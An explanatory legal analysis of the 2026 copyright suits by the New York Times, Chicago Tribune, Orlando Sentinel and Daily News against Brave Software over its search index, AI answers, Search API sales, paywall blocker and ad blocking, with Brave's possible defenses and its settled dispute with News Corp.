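# Brave Software's defense against the New York Times and three other newspapers

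## The two lawsuits and the Brave products they attack

Brave Software is a San Francisco company that makes a web browser and a search engine. It launched the browser in 2016 as an ad-blocking, privacy-focused rival to Google's Chrome, and added the search engine in 2021 after buying Tailcat, a European search project. By February 2026 the browser had 109 million monthly users, according to PPC Land, an online advertising trade site. Brave also charges other companies, including AI developers, to send queries to its search engine and receive results and page text.

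On November 2, 2026, four American newspapers sued Brave in federal court in Manhattan. The New York Times filed one suit, and the companies that own the Chicago Tribune, the Orlando Sentinel and the New York Daily News filed the other. The papers say that Brave copies their articles without permission, sells the text to AI companies, repeats it in its own AI-written answers, helps readers get past paywalls, and earns advertising money while blocking the papers' ads. Brave's general position is that it runs a search engine and that search engines have to copy the web. It has made that argument in federal court in California, in a suit against News Corp, the owner of The Wall Street Journal. But only part of what the four newspapers attack is search in the ordinary sense.

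### Who sued, and what they want

Both New York suits are in the US District Court for the Southern District of New York. The Times's case is number 26-cv-9549. The other, number 26-cv-9554, has three plaintiffs: Daily News, LP; Chicago Tribune Company, LLC; and Orlando Sentinel Communications Company, LLC. *New York Times and three papers sue Brave over AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the complaints share most of their wording and that one lawyer, Steven Lieberman of the Washington firm Rothwell, Figg, Ernst & Manbeck, signed both. In both complaints, the publishers liken Brave to "a burglar" and to an AI "fence", a dealer in stolen goods.

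In both complaints, the publishers name Anthropic, Perplexity, Mistral, xAI and Cohere as Brave customers, according to *New York Times and three other US papers sue Brave* (Stanciuc, 2026). Brave is the only defendant in either case, so for now it has to answer alone for text that its customers requested and used.

The plaintiffs want a jury trial, damages, the advertising revenue Brave earned while blocking their ads, and a court order to stop the whole practice. According to *New York Times, Chicago Tribune Sue Brave Over AI Copyright Claims* (Katz, 2026), they say Brave profits from their journalism without paying and may reduce the subscriptions, advertising and licensing fees they depend on. The Times has the most at stake by size, with more than 13 million paying subscribers in June 2026. Its complaint also covers the sports site The Athletic and the product-review site Wirecutter.

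The three smaller papers are already suing OpenAI and Microsoft over copying for AI, and the Times has sued OpenAI and Perplexity. Brave had not answered either complaint in court when Rijo wrote on November 3. The publishers' claims about Brave's conduct are allegations that no court has ruled on.

### How the products work

A search engine answers queries from an index built beforehand rather than by reading the live web. A program called a crawler visits web pages, copies them, and follows their links to find more. Other software then sorts the copies into the index, a database that lets the engine quickly find pages matching a query. The News Media Alliance (2025), a publishers' trade group, cites testimony in which Google's vice president for search described crawling the web to build an index of hundreds of billions of documents.

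Brave's index is smaller. Bot Mutiny's *Brave Sued by NYT, Daily News, Tribune, Sentinel* (2026) reports that the three newspapers quote Brave's own figure of "over 30 billion webpages". That figure may well be old, since Novaknown's *New York Times Sues Brave Over Selling Its Articles to AI Companies* (2026) puts the index at 40 billion pages by February 2026. For copyright purposes, the size matters less than the fact that Brave copies a page before anyone has searched for it. A site owner can normally turn a crawler away by naming it in robots.txt, a text file on the site, but the newspapers say they cannot do that because Brave has never disclosed its crawler's name.

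Brave sells access to this index through the Brave Search API (application programming interface), which lets other companies' software query the index directly. When someone asks a chatbot about this morning's news, for example, the chatbot company's software can send Brave a query. Brave finds matching pages in its index and sends back results with text from those pages, which the chatbot's language model uses to write an answer. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. Brave charges $5 per 1,000 searches.

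Novaknown reports that some API plans also include "storage rights", which let the customer keep what it receives. These rights are relevant to the newspapers' further allegation that AI companies use Brave's text to train their models as well as to answer questions. The amount of text also matters, because selling a link with a snippet (a short extract of the page) is different from selling almost a whole article, which the Times says the API returned in the newspaper's own test.

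Ask Brave runs the same sequence inside Brave's own search engine. The user types a question, Brave pulls material from its index, and a language model uses that material to write an answer, a process Brave calls "AI Grounding". PPC Land reports that the feature launched on September 29, 2025, when Brave was already giving AI-generated answers to more than 15 million of the roughly 50 million queries it handled each day. Brave can say that somebody else wrote the final answer when the API is used, but not when Ask Brave is. The publishers allege that one Ask Brave answer reproduced more than 1,200 words of a Chicago Tribune article.

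The newspapers also object to what Brave's browser does on their own sites. Its "Paywall blocker" setting lets readers open articles that publishers reserve for subscribers. Brave promotes the setting with the words "Bypass Paywalls", according to the complaint as quoted by Bot Mutiny. Slashdot's *The New York Times Sues Brave Web Browser For AI Scraping* (2026) reports a further allegation that Brave advertises it as working on "hundreds of top publishers". The browser also blocks the ads on a newspaper's pages, so the newspaper loses the income from those views, while Brave sells its own ads elsewhere in the browser and in its search results.

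### The five counts

According to Rijo, both complaints contain the same five counts. Stanciuc confirms all five for the three smaller papers but relays only a report of copyright and circumvention claims for the Times. Rijo compares the two complaints more fully and quotes the fifth count from both.

| Count | Legal basis | What the publishers attack |
|---|---|---|
| Direct infringement | 17 U.S.C. § 501 | Copies Brave made for its index; copies it delivered through Ask Brave, the Search API and the browser |
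| Contributory infringement | Copyright case law | Brave's alleged part in inducing and supplying infringement by its users and AI customers |
| Vicarious infringement | Copyright case law | Brave's alleged control over its products and its profit from each API response |
| Circumvention | 17 U.S.C. § 1201(a)(1)(A) and (a)(2) | The browser's paywall blocker |
| Unjust enrichment | New York state law | Blocking the publishers' ads while selling Brave's own |

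Direct infringement is the broadest claim and covers every product. The publishers also need their claims of contributory and vicarious infringement in case a court decides that an AI company or a reader did the copying. Both are forms of secondary liability, which is responsibility for someone else's infringement. They require proof of that infringement, so Brave is not secondarily liable for a customer's lawful use of an article.

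Circumvention means getting around a technical lock on a copyrighted work. Congress restricted it in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. Of the two provisions in the table, § 1201(a)(1)(A) forbids breaking the lock, and § 1201(a)(2) forbids supplying others with the tool to break it. The publishers invoke both provisions against a setting that readers turn on themselves.

The unjust enrichment claim differs from the others. Unjust enrichment is a claim to recover a gain that someone made at another's expense and should in fairness give back. The publishers state in both complaints that this count "does not depend on any copying, reproduction, or distribution" of their content. They seek advertising money, and would seek it even from a browser company that had never built a search index.

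### The four fair use factors

Fair use, a rule of US law in 17 U.S.C. § 107, allows some copying without the copyright owner's permission. Brave has already asked the California court to declare its indexing fair use. In New York, Brave had filed no pleading by November 3, so it could still raise the defense but had not yet done so. A judge deciding fair use must consider four factors together, with no fixed weight for any of them.

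One factor is the purpose and character of the use. Courts favor copying for study or criticism over commercial copying, and they favor transformative use, which has a different purpose or character from the original. A searchable index seems to differ in purpose from a newspaper far more than text that tells a reader the news does. Courts also consider the nature of the copied work, which helps Brave a little because copyright protects factual writing less than fiction, though it still protects the reporter's wording.

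Courts also consider how much of the whole work was copied and, to some extent, whether the copier took the best part. The remaining factor is the effect on the market for the original, including the market for licenses to use it. Market substitution occurs when a copy serves readers or buyers in place of the original. The Times alleged such substitution in its December 2025 suit against Perplexity. Bloomberg Government's *News Outlets' Perplexity AI Suits Strike at Existential Threat* (2026) reports that the newspaper cited Perplexity's "skip the links" tagline as an admission that the product replaces a visit to the source.

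These questions can have different answers for different Brave products. In *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), the Supreme Court tied the fair use analysis to the particular use, so the same copy may be fair for one purpose and unfair for another. A court could find that Brave's copy of an article in its index is fair use, but that delivering the same article to a customer through the API is not. Fair use is also not a direct defense to the unjust enrichment count, which the publishers have framed so that it does not depend on copying.

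### What Brave could owe

A copyright owner who wins can ask for actual losses and the infringer's profits, or can choose statutory damages, which need no proof of loss. Under 17 U.S.C. § 504(c), statutory damages range from $750 to $30,000 per infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. The owner collects only one award per work, however many times the infringer copied it. Times spokesperson Graham James says Brave ignored repeated requests to stop, and proof of that would help the newspaper argue for the higher maximum.

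The total statutory damages then depend on what counts as a "work." Under § 504(c)(1), "all the parts of a compilation or derivative work constitute one work." A compilation is a collection such as an anthology or an encyclopedia, and a printed newspaper fits this description because it contains dozens of articles that an editor has selected and arranged. The three smaller papers list their registrations by issue. Rijo reports more than 9,000 issues for the Daily News, 15,000 for the Chicago Tribune and 8,500 for the Orlando Sentinel, or about 32,500 in total. Those issues contain over two million articles, or around sixty per issue.

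Multiplying out, on the assumption that Brave infringed every one of them, gives the following.

| Unit | At $750 | At $30,000 | At $150,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,500 issues | $24.4 million | $975 million | $4.9 billion |
| 2 million articles | $1.5 billion | $60 billion | $300 billion |

The federal appeals court that covers New York has dealt with a similar dispute in music. In *Bryant v. Media Right Productions* (2010), it allowed only one award per album, even though customers could buy the songs individually online, because the copyright owners had issued them as albums. In *EMI Christian Music Group v. MP3tunes* (2016), it allowed a separate award for each song that the record companies had also released individually. Newspapers print and register whole issues, so Brave can argue for one award per issue. But they also post articles individually on the web, where Brave's crawler found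 them, and the publishers will surely argue that this makes each article a separate work.

The answer would matter even more to the Times. It claims over 10 million registered works, which would mean $7.5 billion in damages at the minimum rate and $1.5 trillion at the maximum. The Times has printed only some 60,000 daily issues since 1851, so most of those works must be smaller than a full issue. Novaknown reports that the Times cites damages of up to $150,000 per article, a figure based on counting each article as a separate work.

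No court is going to order a browser company to pay $300 billion, let alone a trillion. The publishers would have to show infringement of each work they want money for, and some of their registrations may not match what is in a web index. For example, 15,000 daily issues is about 41 years of the Chicago Tribune, and if those issues run unbroken to the present, the earliest predate the web. The jury also has wide freedom to choose a sum within the statutory range. The table leaves out damages for circumvention, which have a separate scale of $200 to $2,500 per violation under 17 U.S.C. § 1203.

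Brian Brown, Brave's chief business officer, told The Information for *The Little-Known Search and Browser Startup* (2025) that the company's annualized revenue, one month's revenue times twelve, passed $100 million in early 2025. He declined to give a newer figure. The total covers the whole company. Most of it came from search, but that includes ads in search results as well as API sales, so the part Brave earned by selling page text is smaller, by an amount Brown did not disclose. Bot Mutiny quotes the three papers' allegation that Brave "has made more than $100 million by copying and reselling publishers' work". If that is the same $100 million, the papers have attributed all of Brave's revenue to the conduct they are suing over.

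If Brave's revenue is $100 million a year, the lowest figure in the table equals about three months of it. That would hurt, but a company of Brave's size might survive it. Counting by article at the same minimum rate brings the total to fifteen years' revenue, not including anything the Times might seek.

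## What Brave has said and filed since it was sued

Brave gave no public reply on the day the newspapers sued. Reuters, TechCrunch and The Verge all asked it for comment on November 2 and had heard nothing when they published, according to Bot Mutiny. Reuters could not yet name a lawyer for the company. Perplexity, a Brave customer that does not speak for Brave, did comment. The Verge quoted Jesse Dwyer, Perplexity's chief communications officer, as saying that the Times was "overpaying its attorneys and underpaying its journalists" and that the suit contained disinformation. The quoted remark does not identify anything false in the suit.

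Some later coverage reads as if Brave had replied. On November 11, Novaknown wrote that Brave "says it is doing what every search engine does", but the Brave statement it quotes is from July 2023, two years before Ask Brave existed. In that statement, Brave asserted a right to sell its search engine's output, which is relevant to the parts of the direct infringement count that concern the index and the API. The statement does not cover the paywall blocker or the ads.

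News searches up to December 5, 2026 found no later statement from Brave about the New York suits, and no report of the assigned judge, Brave's lawyers, service of the complaints, an extension, a motion or an answer. Brave may still have filed something, since news outlets rarely report an agreed extension or a lawyer's notice of appearance. The law firm Goodwin Procter represented Brave in its first complaint against News Corp, Brave (2025), but the company could hire different lawyers for the New York suits.

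Brave can ignore reporters without hurting its defense in court, but if it answers the complaints without denying a factual allegation, it admits that allegation under Rule 8 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. The rule makes an exception for the amount of damages.

### When Brave has to respond

Under Rule 12(a), Brave has 21 days to respond after the newspapers serve it, which means formally delivering the complaint and a court summons. The 21 days are counted from service, not from the filing of the suit.

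Plaintiffs can also mail the complaint with a request that the defendant waive formal service. A US defendant that agrees gets 60 days to answer the complaint, counted from the date the plaintiffs sent the request. One that refuses without good cause has to pay the cost of formal service.

If the publishers sent Brave a waiver request on November 2, 2026, and Brave accepted, the 60-day period to respond would end on Friday, January 1, 2027, a federal holiday. Rule 6(a) extends a period that ends on a weekend or holiday to the next working day, so Brave's response would be due on Monday, January 4.

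The publishers may not have served Brave that quickly. Rule 4(m) ordinarily gives plaintiffs 90 days from filing to serve a defendant in the United States. The ninetieth day here is a Sunday, so the deadline is Monday, February 1, 2027.

| What the publishers did | Brave's response due |
|---|---|
| Served Brave on November 2, 2026 | November 23, 2026 |
| Sent a waiver request on November 2, which Brave accepted | January 4, 2027 |
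| Served Brave on February 1, 2027 | February 22, 2027 |

So Brave could have filed nothing by early December and still be on time, unless the publishers served it within days of suing and gave it no extension. Brave's deadline may also differ between the two cases, because the Times has to serve it in one and the other three papers have to serve it in the other.

Extensions are common in large cases. The Times sued Perplexity on December 5, 2025, according to Law360's *The New York Times Company v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2025). The Chicago Tribune sued separately at about the same time. Law360's *Chicago Tribune Company, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2025) dates news of Perplexity's motion to dismiss parts of both suits to March 2, 2026, almost three months after the Times sued. A similar interval would give Brave until late January 2027.

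If Brave missed its deadline, the publishers could ask for a default and then a default judgment. Brave is unlikely to let that happen, since it has already gone to court twice over the same search index.

### Answering the complaints

In an answer, Brave would respond to each complaint paragraph by paragraph, admitting or denying each allegation or saying that it lacks the knowledge to do either. The three smaller papers' complaint alone is 69 pages long. Brave would have to take a position on several points on which the public has so far heard only from the newspapers, such as whether it has kept its crawler's name secret and whether it ignored the Times's requests to stop.

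Brave would also list its affirmative defenses, such as fair use, which are grounds for winning even if the plaintiffs' allegations are true. It would have to bring any claims of its own that arise from the same events, because under Rule 13(a) a defendant who leaves out such a counterclaim generally loses the right to bring it later.

Brave could model those counterclaims on its 2025 complaint against News Corp, in which it sought declaratory judgments that it had not infringed, that News Corp had misused its copyrights, and that Brave had broken no contract. News Corp has since answered the refiled California suit with infringement counterclaims, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that tracks AI copyright cases.

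A defendant that has filed an answer can still argue that some counts are legally defective. Brave could do so by moving for judgment on the pleadings under Rule 12(c), and the judge would apply much the same test as on a motion to dismiss.

### Asking the judge to dismiss some counts

On a motion to dismiss under Rule 12(b)(6), the judge assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true and decides whether they plausibly show a violation of the law. Brave could move to dismiss only one of the five counts. It would not have to answer the complaint until 14 days after the ruling, and most courts extend that delay to the counts the motion does not challenge.

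AI companies have tried this repeatedly in the same New York court. Cohere, one of the customers the newspapers name, lost its attempt in November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Condé Nast Copyright Lawsuit Over Cohere's AI Training Advances* (2025) reports that Judge Colleen McMahon let a group of publishers proceed with claims over Cohere's AI outputs and over secondary liability. The publishers' examples of infringement by Cohere's users came from their own investigator's use of the product. McMahon found 75 such examples sufficient at that stage, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025). Her finding is unhelpful to Brave because the newspapers also rely on tests they ran themselves.

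OpenAI did better a month later against the publisher Ziff Davis. Judge Sidney Stein (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, dismissed two of the six claims OpenAI had challenged and part of a third, and let the other three proceed.

The newspapers suing Brave have already fought a motion of this kind. Perplexity argued that the Times and the Chicago Tribune had not alleged "volition", meaning conduct by Perplexity itself that caused the copying. In May 2026, the two papers replied that Perplexity could not blame users for the output of a system it had built, Law360 reports. In June 2026, OpenAI challenged a single count, telling the court that the Supreme Court's decision in *Cox v. Sony* ruled out a contributory infringement claim by four news companies, according to Law360's *Ziff Davis, Inc. et al v. OpenAI, Inc. et al* (2025).

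Brave can make both arguments. It can also argue that federal copyright law displaces the New York unjust enrichment claim, a legal question that a judge can often decide from the complaint alone.

A successful motion would narrow the case and spare Brave some of the evidence-gathering, but the newspapers might be able to revive the dismissed claims, since judges often let plaintiffs rewrite them and try again. Brave could also still face very large statutory damages if the direct infringement claim remained.

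### Why fair use usually has to wait

Brave would have to prove fair use, and it would have little opportunity to do so on a motion to dismiss, because the judge normally looks only at the complaint and the documents it relies on. Brave may have good evidence that its sales do not deprive the newspapers of subscriptions or licensing fees, for example, but the judge could not weigh it yet.

There are exceptions, mostly where a judge needs only to compare the two works. In *Brownmark Films v. Comedy Partners* (2012), the federal appeals court in Chicago upheld the dismissal of a suit over a *South Park* parody of a music video on that basis. The federal appeals court in New York has been less receptive. In *TCA Television v. McCollum* (2016), it rejected a trial judge's early finding that a play had made fair use of Abbott and Costello's "Who's on First?" routine, although it upheld the dismissal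 because the plaintiffs had not adequately alleged a valid copyright.

To judge Brave's business, the court would need to know how much of an article the API usually returns, what customers do with it, and whether those customers would otherwise have paid the newspapers. Comparing two texts cannot establish all of this. The Times's test is evidence that the API can return nearly a whole story, but it does not show how often that happens.

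In the OpenAI litigation, both sides measured how often ChatGPT copied text word for word. PPC Land reports that OpenAI's expert searched a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 instances, a rate of 0.00012 percent. The plaintiffs' experts got 0.00011 percent for the Times and the Daily News group. The longest matching passages were only 29 and 43 words. After a court fight over the data, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI in November 2025 to produce the conversations.

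A similar sample of Brave's API responses may well contain far more long extracts, because Brave's API exists to deliver text from web pages, while ChatGPT usually composes its own sentences. Either side might want to know how common such extracts are, but a complaint can't show that.

The OpenAI figures came up at summary judgment, where a judge can decide a case without a trial if the evidence leaves no real dispute about the important facts. Courts often decide fair use at this stage, but reaching it can take years. The Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, and Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) reports that the parties presented their summary judgment arguments only in September 2026.

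### Moving the cases to California

Under 28 U.S.C. § 1404(a), a judge can transfer a case to another federal district for the convenience of the parties and witnesses if the plaintiffs could have sued there. The newspapers could have sued Brave in the Northern District of California, where it has its headquarters. Judge Jon Tigar in Oakland is already overseeing the California case, in which News Corp (2026) filed its counterclaims. Brave could argue that one court should hear all the evidence about how its search engine works.

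The publishers would reply that they chose New York. Judges give a plaintiff's choice of court more weight when the plaintiff sues at home, which helps the Times and the Daily News more than the papers in Chicago and Orlando. Fortune (2025) reported in August that Perplexity, another San Francisco company, had failed to get News Corp's suit against it dismissed or transferred out of the same New York court.

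Brave's pending case in Oakland does not automatically entitle it to have the newspapers' suit heard there. Courts often prefer the first of two overlapping suits, but that preference is strongest when both suits involve the same parties, and the four newspapers are not parties to Brave's dispute with News Corp.

A transfer could affect the result as well as travel costs. A California judge would follow the copyright rulings of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, instead of those of the Second Circuit, which covers New York. The law governing the unjust enrichment claim would not change, because a judge who receives a case under § 1404(a) applies the state law the original court would have applied.

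A request for a convenience transfer does not suspend the deadline for responding to the complaint, so Brave would still have to respond on time or get an extension. Under Rule 12(h), it would lose any objection to personal jurisdiction or improper venue that it did not raise in its first Rule 12 motion or, if it made none, in its answer. Brave could agree to waive formal service without losing either objection.

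### Asking for a pause

A judge can also pause, or "stay," a case while another court deals with an overlapping question. In *Landis v. North American Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court said the party asking for a stay must justify it, and must show a clear case of hardship in going forward if the delay might harm the other side.

Brave could ask the New York court to wait for the Oakland court, where it is seeking a ruling on its own indexing, or for Stein's decision on summary judgment in the OpenAI litigation. All four newspapers are plaintiffs in the OpenAI litigation, and Rijo reports that the motions there cover more than 10.8 million works. But that litigation concerns ChatGPT and the training of AI models, and a ruling would not settle whether Brave may sell pages from a search index, let alone block ads. The newspapers' suits against Perplexity are before a different judge, Loretta Preska,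 and have not been joined with the OpenAI cases.

In the Ziff Davis case, OpenAI asked to put some of the claims on hold, and Stein refused for a claim that had survived the motion to dismiss. That is a slight reason to think a pause might be refused in Brave's case too. The newspapers would have a further objection to a pause, since they say Brave is selling their articles now and want a court order to stop it.

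Waiting for the Oakland case also carries a risk for Brave. A win there would not bind the four newspapers, because they are not parties to that case, so they could still contest every point. If Brave lost, they could ask the New York judge to treat any identical issue as already decided against Brave. The Supreme Court allowed this in *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979) where the result would be fair to the defendant.

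## Brave's own lawsuit against News Corp

Brave can no longer ask the New York court to wait for the Oakland case, because that case is over. On December 2, 2026, a month after the four newspapers sued, Brave and News Corp agreed to drop all their claims against each other "with prejudice", meaning neither side can bring them again. The companies did not disclose the terms (Katz, 2026, *News Corp Ends Legal Battle With Brave Over AI Copyright Claims*). The court closed the case on December 3 without deciding whether Brave's use of news articles for AI was fair use (久遠, 2026, *ニューズ・コープとBrave、AI向け記事収集めぐる著作権訴訟を取り下げ*, on the Japanese trade site Media Innovation).

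Brave's California filings are still the fullest statement of its legal position. Besides fair use, Brave argued there that News Corp was misusing its copyrights and that the terms of News Corp's websites did not bind Brave. No report so far shows Brave making either argument in New York.

### The letter and the first suit

News Corp's lawyers wrote to Brendan Eich, Brave's founder and chief executive, on February 27, 2025. They accused Brave of copying articles with a crawler that did not identify itself, selling the text to AI companies, drawing readers away with AI-written summaries, and violating the websites' terms of service. Reuters quoted the letter's charge of "widescale theft of intellectual property" (Stempel, 2025).

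News Corp told Brave to stop and to pay for past use. It also asked for information that would help it set a price, such as which AI companies had received its articles and on what commercial terms, and how many people had seen summaries containing its text. It gave Brave 14 days to agree and pointed out that it was already suing Perplexity for statutory damages.

Brave sued on March 12, the day before the deadline. The Declaratory Judgment Act allows a company facing a real threat of a lawsuit to ask a court to settle the question first, so that possible damages don't keep growing while it waits. Suing first can also let the company choose the court. Brave chose its home district, while News Corp's companies were suing Perplexity in Manhattan.

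In its complaint, Brave Software (2025) asked for three declarations:

1. Brave does not infringe News Corp's copyrights by indexing its pages, summarizing them and providing snippets, because all of this is fair use.
2. News Corp's attempt to enforce its copyrights against those uses is copyright misuse, which bars any infringement claim based on them.
3. Brave has not breached the terms of service of News Corp's websites.

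Brave also said the dispute was about competition. It said that Google had nearly 90% of the search market and Brave less than 1%, and that only Google, Microsoft and Brave had built search engines at scale in the United States. Brave argued that if News Corp could charge for indexing, only Google and Microsoft could afford to run a search engine. That is a good reason to protect indexing, but a weaker reason to let Brave sell long extracts to AI companies, because a search engine can operate without those sales.

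According to Law360's *Brave Software, Inc. v. News Corporation* (2025), the case went to Judge Charles Breyer in San Francisco. It lasted three months, until the two sides agreed in June 2025 to dismiss it without prejudice, which left Brave free to sue again. Each side paid its own costs, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Brave Software, News Corp. voluntarily dismiss case* (2025).

### A year of talks and a second suit

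The dismissal was meant to leave room for a license deal, according to News Corp's *Defendants' Answer and Counterclaims* (2026). News Corp says that it negotiated in good faith and believed it had an agreement, and that Brave then walked away. It says the talks lasted "nearly a year" in one passage and "over a year" in another. It also denies part of Brave's description of these exchanges.

In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994), the Supreme Court declined to count a request for permission against a claim of fair use. The rap group 2 Live Crew had asked for permission to parody a song and been refused. The Court said that the group might simply have been trying to avoid a lawsuit, and that a fair use needs no permission. Brave could cite the case if the newspapers argue that a company that spends a year negotiating a license must know it needs one.

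Brave filed its second suit on May 19, 2026. Bloomberg Law's *News Corp., Dow Jones Sued by Browser Seeking to Avoid IP Claims* (2026) reports that Brave again asked the court to rule that its indexing and summaries were fair use. It kept the misuse and contract claims too. News Corp's paragraph-by-paragraph answer gives a fair idea of what had changed:

- Brave added an account of the 2025 suit and the communications that followed.
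- It said more about News Corp's ties to California, including a Dow Jones office in San Francisco, probably because it expected a fight over jurisdiction.
- It accused News Corp of attacking its "core, traditional search engine product".

Brave also repeated its warning about the development of generative AI. In 2025 it had said many people considered the technology the most important innovation "of our generation". Stempel (2026) quotes the newer wording as "the most important innovation so far this century".

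### News Corp's reply

News Corp answered on July 21, 2026. It said that its companies "have never objected to lawful search engine activity", meaning a search engine whose crawler publishers can identify and block, and which shows brief snippets with links to the source. It said it had not complained when Brave launched its search engine, but that it objected to the Search API, which Brave introduced in May 2023. News Corp described the API as resale of its journalism to companies that could have bought a license from News Corp instead.

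Two News Corp subsidiaries, Dow Jones and NYP Holdings, brought counterclaims over The Wall Street Journal and the New York Post. One count covered the copies Brave made to build its API products, and the other covered the text Brave delivered to business customers. Unlike the four newspapers, the subsidiaries made no claims over secondary liability, paywalls or ad blocking, although News Corp mentioned a 2016 dispute with newspapers over Brave's ads.

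News Corp's reply answers much of Brave's complaint, but News Corp asked for broader orders than the reply suggests. It wanted the court to order the destruction of any index that contained its articles, or that Brave could not show to be free of them. Brave's search engine and API share an index, so unless the court distinguished between the two uses, Brave would have had to remove News Corp's articles from its search engine as well, even though News Corp said it did not object to the search engine. Brave therefore had some reason to say that its search engine was under attack, although News Corp was mainly targeting the resale business.

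News Corp also alleged that Brave stopped indexing its sites around March 2025, when Brave first sued. It made this allegation "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a party believes but cannot yet prove. News Corp believed the halt was temporary and meant to limit the damages Brave might owe. It added that Brave was still copying its articles from elsewhere on the web.

If this is true, it helped Brave against News Corp by shortening the period of copying from News Corp's own sites that Brave might have to pay for. But it could hurt Brave in New York. The Times says that Brave ignored its repeated requests to stop, and News Corp alleged that Brave was still delivering Times articles in July 2026. The newspapers can ask why Brave could drop News Corp's sites within weeks of a letter but did not drop theirs. Brave might answer that dropping a site also hides it from people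 searching for news, which many publishers would not want.

Brave would normally have had until August 11, 2026, to respond to the counterclaims, which News Corp filed 21 days earlier. No report describes a response, a trial schedule or a ruling by Judge Tigar on any of the three declarations. News Corp's British and Australian subsidiaries had asked him to dismiss the claims against them, and there is no report of a decision on that request.

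### Copyright misuse

Courts developed the misuse defense by analogy with patent law. A copyright owner who uses a copyright to control something it doesn't cover can lose the right to enforce it until the misuse ends. In *Lasercomb America v. Reynolds* (1990), the federal appeals court in Richmond refused to enforce a software copyright because the owner's standard license barred customers from developing competing software for 99 years. The defense succeeded even though the defendants had plainly infringed by copying the program outright and had not agreed to that clause.

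The Ninth Circuit accepted the misuse defense in *Practice Management v. American Medical Association* (1997). The association had licensed its medical billing codes to a federal agency on condition that the agency use no competing codes. The publisher that raised misuse had sued first, seeking a declaration, as Brave did.

Brave made two versions of the misuse argument. In one, it said that News Corp was threatening to sue to stop Brave's fair use or make Brave pay for it. But if Brave's use was fair, Brave would win without the misuse argument, and if it was not fair, News Corp was entitled to ask for payment. The argument could make a difference only if some of Brave's uses were fair and others were not, for example if indexing was fair use but selling long extracts was not. Brave could then say that News Corp had demanded too much and should not be able to enforce its copyrights even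 against the extracts.

A court would probably hesitate to go that far. Copyright owners often demand payment for uses that turn out to be fair, and few would make such demands if they could lose their rights over one that overreached. Courts generally do not treat a good-faith attempt to enforce a copyright as misuse.

In the other version, News Corp was demanding payment for its website content in general, including material that copyright does not protect, such as facts. Brave's complaint says the letter demanded payment for "News Corp content" without regard to copyright. But the complaint weakens this point by quoting the demand for compensation, which refers to "News Corp's copyrighted content".

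The websites' terms are better evidence for Brave, because Brave says they restrict the use of all content, whether or not copyright protects it. Brave could cite *Assessment Technologies v. WIREdata* (2003), in which the federal appeals court in Chicago criticized a software company for using its copyright to keep others from public property-tax data, and suggested this might be copyright misuse. That data was not available elsewhere in complete form. Brave would have more trouble showing that News Corp was keeping others from using facts, because other outlets report much of the same news and Brave was copying News Corp's wording.

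Brave also called the misuse anticompetitive and pointed out that News Corp is a partner of Google. This fits awkwardly with Brave's fair use argument, which relies on News Corp not running a search engine. Without one, News Corp would gain little directly from driving a search company out of business. News Corp denied the misuse claim in its answer, and the case ended before it had to argue the point.

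Brave could raise misuse as an affirmative defense in New York, but it would need evidence about the four newspapers' own conduct, since News Corp's letter does not show that the Times overreached. In *Associated Press v. Meltwater* (2013), Judge Denise Cote of the same court rejected a misuse defense from a news-monitoring service that had also compared itself to a search engine. Misuse would also not be a defense to the unjust enrichment count, which does not rest on a copyright.

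### Whether website terms bind Brave

In its letter, News Corp relied on terms of service that prohibit scraping, the automated extraction of text and data from web pages. A contract claim can help a publisher because fair use is a defense to copyright infringement but not to breach of contract. Brave could have won on fair use and still owed money for breaking a promise not to copy, so it asked for a separate declaration.

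Brave first argued that it had never made such a promise. It described the terms as "browse-wrap" and "click-wrap". Browse-wrap terms are linked from a website and are meant to bind anyone who uses the site, while click-wrap terms require the visitor to click a button to accept them. A crawler normally requests the page without clicking anything.

In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), the Ninth Circuit refused to hold an online shopper to browse-wrap terms because the site had not given him enough notice of them. But in *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), the Second Circuit upheld an order against a company that used software to query a database of website owners every day. The company knew the database's terms and kept querying it. Brave looks more like that company than the shopper. It certainly knew about News Corp's terms once it had received the letter. But if it stopped crawling News Corp's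 sites a few weeks later, there was little copying after the letter to sue over.

Brave also objected that the terms were "contracts of adhesion", which visitors must accept or reject without negotiating. That objection is weak by itself, because courts routinely enforce such contracts.

Preemption is Brave's better argument. Under 17 U.S.C. § 301, the Copyright Act displaces a state-law claim that concerns the kind of material copyright covers and asserts a right equivalent to one copyright gives, such as the right to control copying. Brave argued that News Corp's contract claim met both conditions because the alleged breach consisted of copying and selling "copyrighted News Corp content".

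The usual objection is that a contract is different because it binds only the people who agreed to it, whereas a copyright binds everyone. The federal appeals court in Chicago relied on this difference in *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), when it enforced a license on a database of telephone listings. More recent decisions about websites favor Brave:

- In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), the Second Circuit held that the Copyright Act preempted a lyrics website's claim that Google had broken its terms by using its transcriptions in search results.
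- In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), Judge William Alsup of the Northern District of California dismissed claims over the scraping and sale of public posts, partly because X was trying to create its own private version of copyright law.

Copyright law could displace the terms even if, as Brave argued in its misuse claim, they cover unprotected material. The Second Circuit held in *National Basketball Association v. Motorola* (1997) that preemption can extend to unprotected facts contained in the kind of work that copyright covers.

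Preemption might not defeat every term. For example, a rule against disguised crawlers concerns how a visitor behaves on the site, and a court might find that it protects something other than a right to control copying.

News Corp denied Brave's contract arguments but brought no contract claim. None of the five counts in the New York suits is for breach of contract, so Brave doesn't need this defense there unless the newspapers add a contract claim. Preemption would be harder to use against the unjust enrichment count because the newspapers base that count on advertising revenue.

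### What the settlement changes in New York

The settlement spares Brave the risk of a loss in Oakland that the newspapers could have used against it. A win would not have bound the newspapers, under the rule the Supreme Court confirmed in *Taylor v. Sturgell* (2008). This may be one reason Brave settled a month after the newspapers sued, though neither company has explained why.

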